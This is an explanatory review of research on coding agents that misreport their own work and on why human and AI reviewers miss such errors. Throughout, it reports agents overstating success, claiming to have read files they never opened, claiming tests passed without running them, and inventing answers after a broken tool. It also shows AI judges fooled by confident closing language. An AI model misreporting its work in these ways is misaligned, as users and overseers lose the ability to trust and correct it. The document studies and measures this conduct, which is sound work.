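Other agents rely on these reports too. A long task can run over several sessions, and an agent that starts a new session has only what the previous agent wrote down. Yang and colleagues point out that a false claim that passes review may go unchecked from then on, because whoever continues the work reads the report instead of retracing the steps behind it.

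### Unfaithful claims in 435 reports

Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports they sampled from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) built the collection from the logs of open-source developers who had installed a recording tool and agreed to publish their sessions.

Yang and colleagues picked 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 that described work. One researcher compared each report with the session record, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or it clearly went beyond what the record established. A missing test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. For example, "I made the button blue" is faithful if the agent edited the colour and tested nothing, but "the button works in every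 browser" is unfaithful if the agent tried only one.

Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of those, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The rate per claim is lower. Yang and colleagues later tested a detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of these reports, and their published percentages imply that about 484 of the claims (21%) were unfaithful.

An agent can do useful work and still make an unfaithful claim in its report. Baumann and colleagues had a model judge rate the success of SWE-chat sessions from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of the sessions scored at least 50.

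### What agents get wrong in their reports

Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases to classify unfaithful claims. They started with complaints from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a study of 20,574 sessions, and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong. Because a model may agree with a user who is mistaken, they also compared each claim with the record. They classified 339 claims and left another 56 unresolved.

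| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", when some of the page's controls still lacked the requested dropdown |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | "Pending todos: 6 → 14", when the agent had added four to the original six |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Blaming one audio function for a silent app without isolating it as the cause |
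| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A fix "already on that PR", when the pull request had merged an hour before the fix existed |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to more than one category.

Overstated success takes several forms. In 110 claims, part of the required work was missing. In another 71, the code did not work under a condition that the agent had promised to handle. One agent, for instance, raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The code might have looked roughly like this:

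```js
function search(query, pageSize = 20000) { /* ... */ }  // default was 100

search(query, 100);   // the page still passes its own limit
```

The edit was real, but the page never used the new default, so the user would still have seen only 100 results.

In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. In one case, a user had reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create tables and said this ensured they would exist. The routine skipped any block of SQL that began with a comment, and every block did, so it created no tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

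The 339 claims include only those that users noticed. Anyone who tries a missing feature soon discovers the problem, but a wrong count or explanation is easier to overlook. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of these 339.

Some reports may describe the agent's plan more than its work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the steps in each agent's plan, record of actions and report into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and compared the sequences. When agents followed their plans, their reports tended to match the record. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the record (a correlation of 0.55).

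The method could explain part of this correlation. A session spent almost entirely on one kind of action, such as reading files, will match both the plan and the report poorly, which raises both of the correlated measures. The researchers controlled for sequence length but not for this effect.

### A merge on the wrong branch and a fix that was not running

In the case of the 225 passing tests, a user wanted an agent to resolve conflicts in a pull request that a contributor had opened from a fork, which is a separate copy of the repository. The agent merged the changes, ran the tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." With invented branch names, the situation was as follows:

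```
contributor's fork:   fix-provider      <- the pull request tracks this branch
main repository:      pr-fix-provider   <- the agent pushed here
```

The merge and the test results were real, and the push succeeded. But the pull request had not changed, and the user noticed that it still showed conflicts. The agent then tried pushing to a branch with the expected name, which had no effect because it was still using the main repository. It eventually found that the branch was in the fork, pushed the merge there, and confirmed that the pull request no longer had conflicts.

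The code was correct, so more tests would not have helped. The agent could have caught the mistake by looking at the pull request before it wrote the report, as it did at the end.

The "deployed and healthy" report also rested on a genuine result, but for an older commit than the fix. With invented commit identifiers, the record looked something like this:

```
pushed:         commit b7e2   (the fix)
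health check:   commit 91ac   healthy
report:         production "deployed and healthy"
```

Somebody who read only the report would have believed that the fix was live, when the old process was still running.

Yang and colleagues recommend that when an agent says it has completed a task, it state which version it means, what evidence it has, and what remains unchecked. In this case, the agent could have accurately reported, "I pushed b7e2. The last healthy result was for 91ac, so I have not confirmed that the fix is running." Ordinary software could also have compared the two identifiers and flagged the mismatch.

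### The cost of a correction

In 286 cases, Yang and colleagues traced what happened after a user challenged an agent's report. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.29 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. The slowest tenth each took more than 32 minutes of agent time.

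The recorded time covers the agent's responses and tool use, including waits, but not the time the user spent reading and typing in between. It also includes work the agent would have had to do anyway, such as pushing the merge to the right branch, so the false report did not cause all of the recorded time.

Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably about software that still didn't work. The figures also cover only problems that users caught, so they leave out unnoticed errors, including any that later caused much more trouble.

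### Checking a report against the record

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to check reports. It works in three steps:

1. It receives a complete report and the session record up to that point, but nothing that happened afterwards.
2. It lists the claims that the record could confirm or contradict.
3. It compares each claim with the record, using the four categories as a guide to what might be wrong, and returns a verdict with the evidence and its reasons.

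For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |

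Precision is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls. The code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged this claim, but the simple question did not.

Some of FaithDetector's false alarms are debatable. One agent reported that `npm install` had generated a lock file, which lists exact package versions. The human annotators accepted the claim because the file was absent beforehand and the command succeeded. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never checked whether the file existed.

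These results are strong, but they come from sessions in the same collection that Yang and colleagues used to develop the categories. The researchers also acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. This kind of check is also limited by the quality of the record. In the earlier revenue example, the agent's total matched the incomplete rows the tool returned, so a comparison with the record could easily have missed the error.

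### Agents that claimed to have read every file

Real sessions are hard to compare because every task is different. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, therefore built OverclaimBench, in which agents review fixed sets of files. The five tasks are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work. Each task has between 100 and 519 files, which fit within the models' context windows. The prompts asked the agents to state how they had scoped the review.

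The researchers tested twelve models, 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. A program searched each session record for lines that occur in only one file. A file counted as opened if even one such line had reached the agent. If any files remained unopened, a model judge decided whether the agent had disclosed that.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
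|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Claimed a complete review, but left files unopened | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |

The last three rows add up to 774 incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues call the 409 false claims and the 213 silent reports misleading. Together these account for 622 (80.4%) of the incomplete reviews.

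In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6-terra correctly stated that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 accurately reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and described the unread ones as the main gap in its review.

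The table shows six of the twelve models, including those with the lowest and highest rates. Each completed 100 runs.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed complete | Silent | Admitted | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 75.6% |
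| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96.2% |

Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 have almost the same misleading share, but Fable 5 mostly made false claims, while Grok mostly left the gap out of its reports. A study that counted only overclaims, meaning statements that the record contradicts, would put Fable 5 at 73.6% and Grok at 9.8%.

### Is it wrong to leave files unread?

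For an agent reviewing a repository, searching for risky code can be more sensible than opening every file in order.

This is a fair objection to treating the 774 incomplete reviews as failures, but it doesn't excuse the 409 agents that said they had read files they never opened. It is stronger for the 213 reports that didn't state their scope, since readers may not assume that a review covered every file. Still, the prompts included a request for the scope, so these agents omitted something the user wanted to know.

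The benchmark also favours the agents by counting a file as opened if they saw at least one line of it, so it probably undercounts false claims of a full reading. Among runs that opened every file, 17.8% saw less than half of the lines. In another such run, GPT-5.6-sol saw 57% of the lines in the proofs and reported that it had read all 240. The benchmark did not count this claim as false.

Agents can also misreport files they have read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to check, it approved the proof in some runs and stated that every step was justified. The faulty step was the only one without a justification. In these runs the model had restated that step in its correct form, apparently because it recognised a familiar argument and did not check the written proof.

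But the tasks were not typical. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. An agent that changes two files and describes the change has far fewer chances to claim work it did not do.

### Missed defects and subagents

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task, such as an endpoint that returned full payment-card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had opened every file.

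Reading less explains most of this difference. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most defects, 76.8%, partly because many of them were working on the proof task, where the defects were hardest to spot. Overclaims are harmful because they give the user no reason to look again, whereas a user who knows the review was incomplete knows that defects may remain.

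An agent can also divide the reading among subagents, which are additional copies of a model that each do part of the task and report back. In a separate experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the rest.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 600 | 600 |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
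| Misleading reviews | 276 | 183 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

With subagents, the number of misleading reports across all runs fell by a third, from 276 to 183. Subagents also helped the agents find more defects. Among incomplete reviews, however, the share with misleading reports rose, which supports Smyth and colleagues' conclusion that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty. On these tasks, a user would have been better off requiring subagents, while trusting the remaining claims of completeness no more than before.

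### Why the published rates are so far apart

The same set of reports can give very different rates of false claims, depending on the denominator. Suppose agents write 100 reports, 25 of them about unfinished work, and 20 of those 25 claim that the work is finished. Developers make 50 complaints, five of them about these false claims. False claims then appear in 20% of all reports and 80% of reports on unfinished work, and they prompt 10% of complaints.

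Published studies also differ in how serious a false claim has to be to count. In *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild*, Transluce (2026) counted only severe "overselling", in which the agent gave the user a materially better impression of the work than the evidence supported, either blatantly or with serious consequences.

In one severe case, an agent had to ask a user sixteen questions about a product, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned an empty answer every time. The agent still recorded a specific choice for each question in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

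| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with an unfaithful claim | 435 sampled reports | 37.24% |
| Yang and colleagues | Unfaithful claims | 2,356 claims | about 21% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reviews | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reviews | all 1,140 reviews | 54.6% |
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | Inaccurate reports of the agent's own work | 16,118 problems that developers objected to | 22.58% |
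| Transluce | Sessions with severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

The 37.24% and 1.8% figures both describe SWE-chat sessions, but they are compatible because some errors, such as a miscounted to-do list, make a report unfaithful but would hardly qualify as severe. The rate per report is the most useful figure for a developer deciding whether to check a report. The rate among incomplete reviews has a narrower use, which is judging how far to trust an agent's claim to have finished when it has not.

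False successes can also be measured as a share of failed runs. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that they made up 3% to 48% of failures within a single benchmark, depending on the type of task.

### Who decides what the record supports

Even when two readers check the same claims, they can disagree about which ones are supported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether the record supported each of 99 claims, then judged the same claims by hand. The model marked 66 as supported, while the human reader marked only 36. They disagreed on 44 claims, and the model had marked 37 of those as supported. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims in their sessions lacked support.

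Many of the claims that the human reader rejected were clearly unsupported. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had created a pull request, but the record contained no command that would create one. Dhuri found no invented test runs in his small projects, but the first case shows that they still occur in real work.

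Whether other claims count as faithful depends on how strict the standard is. Yang and colleagues accepted a successful `npm install` as evidence that the lock file had been created, but a stricter reader would have counted that claim as unfaithful. Their figure of 37.24% could therefore rise under a stricter rule or fall under a more lenient one. They also left some claims unresolved because the record was incomplete, and these do not count as unfaithful even if they were false.

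This problem affects OverclaimBench less because a program determines which files the agent opened. Its model judge gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete reviews. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed its review was complete or said nothing about completeness, and both count as misleading.

### Mostly one family of models

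Anthropic's Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of SWE-chat sessions in the release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, and for about 69% in a newer one. According to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Claude models wrote 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses whose model is known. The 37.24% figure therefore mainly measures Claude models, and other models could do better or worse.

Inaccurate reports are unlikely to be specific to Claude. In OverclaimBench, all twelve models, from seven developers, gave misleading accounts in more than half of their incomplete reviews, and Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate. The benchmark doesn't measure how often other models write inaccurate reports in everyday work.

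The developers in SWE-chat are also early adopters who work on public projects. Companies with stricter release processes may catch more false reports, or give their agents different instructions. The collection may miss some of the worst sessions, because the recording tool links its logs to commits, and a developer who abandons an agent's work may never commit anything.

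## Why do human and AI reviewers miss these errors?

A developer who doesn't want to rely on an agent's report can review the change itself, or ask another model to do so. The reviewer usually starts from a pull request, which shows the changed lines, a description and whether the tests passed. In this invented example, `users` is a Python dictionary of accounts:

```diff
 def find_user(email):
-    return users[email]        # raises KeyError if there is no such user
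+    return users.get(email)    # returns None instead
```

The description reads "Stop the profile page crashing for deleted users. All 84 tests pass." Both statements are true. The problem is in another file, which the agent did not change and the pull request therefore does not show:

```python
def sign_in(email):
    try:
        user = find_user(email)
    except KeyError:
        return "Please register first"
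    return start_session(user)     # can now run with None
```

The program used to ask visitors with an unknown email address to register. Now it tries to start a session without a user. A reviewer will find this error only by looking up every call to `find_user` or by trying to sign in with an unknown address.

A pull request also normally leaves out the session record, so the reviewer can't tell which commands the agent never ran. The changed lines don't show how outside software behaves, such as whether a login library counts time in seconds or milliseconds.

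Many bugs can't be seen in the lines a pull request changes. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built CRBugBench, a collection of real bugs traced to the pull requests that introduced them. Only 46.1% of the bugs from open-source projects were visible in the changed lines, and only 22.8% of those from a large company's private code. To find the rest, a reviewer had to check other files, know the project or run the program.

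### Descriptions that do not match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. They flagged 406 (1.7%) as clear mismatches. The description claimed changes that the code did not contain in 45.4% of the 432 full or partial mismatches they classified by hand.

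The 1.7% comes from a formula that checks whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the agent changed the types of file the description mentions, and whether the wording fits the kind of task. It is therefore not the rate of false descriptions. The formula can catch a claim to have added tests when there is no test file, but not a false claim to have fixed a bug. In a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, it missed almost half of the mismatches.

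*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions are consistently close in meaning to their code changes. The description of the `find_user` change would also score well, because this measure too checks resemblance rather than truth.

For agents other than GitHub Copilot, a mismatched description usually did not prevent a merge. The published percentages imply that developers merged 107 of these four agents' 172 mismatched pull requests (62%), compared with about 82% of their other pull requests. Across all five agents, developers merged 28.3% of mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others, which suggests that reviewers notice most mismatches, but Copilot accounts for much of that gap. It opened 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and developers merged only about eight of those. Many may have been unfinished drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers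 to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

### How often does a person review the change?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, then compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects. The last two rows are calculations from the paper's counts.

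| | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Only about one in six agent pull requests had a recorded review by a person. But within the same projects, people reviewed agents' work almost exactly as often as other people's. The low overall rate therefore seems to be due more to which projects use agents heavily than to a habit of skipping review for agents' changes.

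In the shared projects, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as asking it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. The category for all other comments includes "lgtm" (looks good to me), so a recorded review may involve very little reading. But a developer may also have read an agent's code carefully before opening the pull request and left no record of it.

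### Too much to read

People who review a change can miss a fault for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. One is the volume of review work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites usage data from more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

AI tools can give reviewers more to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial from late 2024 in which a tool wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who saw the patches spent 5.5% longer reviewing each change, because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. Review times returned to normal once the team hid the patches from reviewers by default. The trial measured time, so it doesn't show whether the extra work made reviewers miss faults. Splitting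 a large change into smaller ones can reduce the reading burden, but it would not have helped with the three-line change to `find_user`.

### Code that looks finished

Wrong code from an agent usually has the same tidy names and comments as correct code, so its appearance gives reviewers little warning. Baumann and colleagues also found that agents in real sessions rarely signal uncertainty.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, code with a defect that made the checks fail, or code that passed them despite a silent defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

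Each participant worked under all three conditions, so differences between people do not explain the result. The result suggests that reviewers rely heavily on visible failures to decide when to look closely.

Labelling code as AI-written might be another way to warn reviewers. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as AI-generated. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, spending an extra 15 seconds, or 60%, on one 25-line section. The distance their eyes jumped between points did not change, which the researchers take as a sign that participants read no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many of these faults participants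 found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped them find more.

### Trust that grows with success

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it. In an older experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), some reviewers started from an AI-written review that already listed the planted faults. They kept almost all of those faults in their final reviews but found barely any others.

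Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This is a self-report, not a measurement. Relaxing checks is partly reasonable, since checking every line of a low-stakes change would waste time if the agent is almost always right. But a reviewer can approve dozens of correct changes without learning that their checks have become too weak to catch a wrong one.

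There is still little direct evidence about today's reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of how AI-written pull requests affect automation bias and fatigue.

### Code that nobody on the team wrote

The person who wrote `sign_in` might remember that it relies on a `KeyError`. If an agent wrote it, perhaps nobody does.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a browser game similar to tic-tac-toe. They compared an agent that edited the students' code with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so students using the chatbot had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about what their own code contained and did.

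All the students then added features using only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, but only because they started with better programs. They did worse once the study adjusted for that difference. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically also tended to understand less, although the study can't show that accepting edits this way was the cause.

The students worked on a small program with GPT-4.1, an old model, and the researchers did not test whether the students could find faults. In a survey of 21 mostly experienced engineers for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. These are opinions, but the students' results make the worry about losing understanding plausible.

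### How many faults do AI reviewers find?

Many teams use AI reviewers to keep up with the volume of code, since fatigue doesn't affect them. Their published detection rates range from 3% to 99%, mostly because the tasks differ so much.

How much AI reviewers miss varies widely between studies. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), they accepted only about 1% of benchmark programs with planted faults, but they also rejected about 14% to 16% of correct programs when they had to explain their verdicts. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested reviewers on 584 pull requests that had introduced real bugs. The best reviewers found about a third of the bugs, and the commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of instruction files for agents, and two of the AI tools raised under 4% of the problems that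 people had raised.

| Study | What the AI reviewed | Faults found | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* | Programs with planted faults | about 99% | 14–16% |
| Yang and colleagues (CRBugBench) | 1,000 open-source pull requests with known bugs | 71.9% (best model) | not measured |
| Shen and colleagues | 90 patches that had passed tests | 55% (best setting) | 6% |
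| *CR-Bench-v2* | 584 pull requests with known bugs | about 33% (best agents) | – |
| *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* | Agents' instruction files | 3–4% (two tools) | – |

Shen and colleagues' test is the most relevant to hidden errors, because every patch, written by an agent for Django, had already passed the original tests of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers classed 35 patches as correct and 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed the stronger tests that Yu and colleagues had built. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the whole repository, run commands and write their own tests.

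| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 11% |

Suppose 17 of every 100 incoming patches are wrong, roughly the share that the stronger tests reject for Django. At medium effort, Opus would reject nine of the wrong patches and approve the other eight. It would also reject about five correct patches. The share of correct patches would rise from 83% of those submitted to 91% of those approved. The review is useful, but a team that treated approval as proof would still merge the eight wrong patches.

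Some of the "wrong" patches may have been fine. A model that checked the labels judged that the original request clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55 patches, and did not require it for 32. The reviewers accepted fewer patches in the first group, so their real miss rate could be lower than the rate in the table. One of the researchers' affiliations, Trust My Bot, develops an AI review tool, though the finding that no setting makes a strong gate would do little to promote it.

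### Looking in the right file and missing the bug

The best result on CRBugBench rose from 47.7% of bugs found in February 2026 to 71.9% in July. A bug counted as found if one of the reviewer's five most important comments identified it. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the company's private code, partly because fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines.

AI reviewers often miss bugs in files they have opened. Across six leading models, reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, from the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model approved a condition that did not do what a code comment and the pull request description both said it should. Running code made up only about 8% of the reviewers' actions.

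Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the CRBugBench bugs. This figure follows largely from the benchmark's design, which sets the human detection rate at 50% because half of the bugs are ones that people caught before merging. To this, Yang and colleagues add the 64.2% of the other half that the AI found. The estimate assumes that people would review just as carefully with an AI review in front of them, which the 2024 experiment gives some reason to doubt.

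CRBugBench does not measure false alarms, but *OpenCodeReview* (2026) shows a trade-off between finding problems and avoiding false alarms. In its benchmark test, Claude Code with two of the models tested found 23% to 29% of the listed problems, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched one. The paper's own tool, which filters out comments that the code contradicts, found only 12% to 20% of the problems, but 25% to 38% of its comments matched one. Some unmatched comments were probably valid, since no list of problems is complete. Still, a developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said that too many false positives lead people to ignore the feedback and miss real issues.

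AI reviewers can also say that invented details are correct. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* describes an instruction file that referred to a nonexistent directory. A human reviewer had objected, but the AI tool OpenCode praised the file for describing the folder structure correctly.

### Judges that trust a confident ending

A model judge can also assess an agent's whole session instead of a code change. Advani tested this on 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, using software to check whether each run left the database in the correct state. False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Independent checking may explain the difference, but Advani cautions that only one domain allowed such checking, and it had only 15 false successes.

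Five judge models then assessed a sample of the runs. Advani measured their accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even when the prompt included the full specification of the correct result.

The judges gave too much credit to confident closing language. These two invented endings could both come from a run in which no refund took place:

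```
Your refund of $245 has been processed.
I was unable to process your refund.
```

The judges tended to believe the first kind of ending and to rate runs with the second kind as failures. They are therefore especially likely to miss a false success, because the agent describes it just as it would describe a real one.

Simple text classifiers, which detect telltale words and short phrases, did better, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks not in their training data. Advani also reports that, when each method flagged 10% of runs, a classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. That comparison is unfair because the published precision and recall imply that false successes were about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can find at most 22% of them. AUROC is a better basis for comparison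 because it does not depend on how common false successes are.

The classifiers' AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse. At the 10% flag rate, half of the flags were false alarms.

A second dataset, AppWorld, covers tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent reported a status, it falsely claimed success in 75.8%. The best judge scored 0.54 and a simple classifier scored 0.95. But the agents used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and the judges saw only lists of the agents' requests to the apps. The results are weak evidence of how often current coding agents make false claims.

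### Shared blind spots

A second model may be a poor check on the first because models can favour their own output. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research that found this bias in models judging open-ended answers. It is less clear how much the bias matters in code review, where the reviewer can test whether the code works.

Two models can also make the same mistake without favouritism, as every model did in the Selenium case. Using models from different companies to avoid shared mistakes did not help much on CRBugBench. A single GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer found 57.3% of the bugs. Combining three reviews raised this to 60.8% when the same model wrote them all, and to 59.8% when three different models did. The extra reviews seem to have helped about as much as a second attempt would, whichever model wrote them.

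Using more models doesn't help if none of them knows the rule that the code breaks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with five Python functions, each containing one planted bug. One function calculated an insurance premium with a fixed 365-day year, when the industry's convention required the actual number of days. AI reviewers found a given bug between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and how easily it could infer such rules from the code.

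### Would better-equipped reviewers catch more?

Defenders of AI review can reply that many of these reviewers had too little to work with and would do much better with the session record, specific criteria or the ability to run code.

Strong evidence suggests that specific criteria help reviewers catch more errors. FaithDetector, which checks each claim against known types of error, caught far more unfaithful claims than the same model did when simply asked to look for them. On CRBugBench, a prompt asking for more comprehensive findings improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. The prompt made almost no difference to Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer, which was already thorough.

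The session record is less useful without such criteria. Advani's judges could read the full conversation, including tool results, and still did little better than chance. These judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

Letting reviewers run code helps only if they use that ability well. Shen and colleagues' reviewers could all run code, but they typically ran tests only once or twice, and they accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Running code can reveal faults that reviewers miss when they only read it. In one CRBugBench task, Claude Opus 5 ran a change to the video downloader yt-dlp on archived web pages and found that the change worked on only two of the nine livestream pages tested.

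For the `find_user` change, an instruction to review carefully would leave the reviewer looking at the same three lines. An instruction to find every caller of a changed function, and run each one with a missing user, leads to `sign_in` and to a test like this:

```python
def test_unknown_email():
    assert sign_in("nobody@example.com") == "Please register first"
```

This test passes on the old code and fails on the new code, so it turns a silent defect into a visible failure. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily caught visible failures.

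## How much reaches production, and what harm has it done?

If nobody writes that test, the `find_user` change goes live. Visitors who get the sign-in error will probably leave without telling anyone. A developer who finds the bug months later may describe the fix as "handle missing user at sign-in", without mentioning that an agent caused it. A benchmark would count the same bug immediately, even if no visitor ever entered an unknown address.

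Published figures can't show how many agent errors reach production. Incident counts leave out errors that nobody noticed or traced to an AI tool, and benchmark rates include faults that would never have affected anyone.

### Tracing a fault to an agent

Researchers find agents' work by looking for traces in the repository. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, list the accounts that make commits, attribution lines in commit messages, and agents' configuration and instruction files. An attribution line looks like this:

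```
Stop the profile page crashing for deleted users

Co-Authored-By: Claude
```

A developer can delete that line, and code copied from a chatbot never had one.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests across 224 organisations by mid-2026. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written by April 2026. Much of the gap is probably AI-written code that left no trace, because although the company was unusually keen on AI, 179 of the 224 organisations were prominent AI developers.

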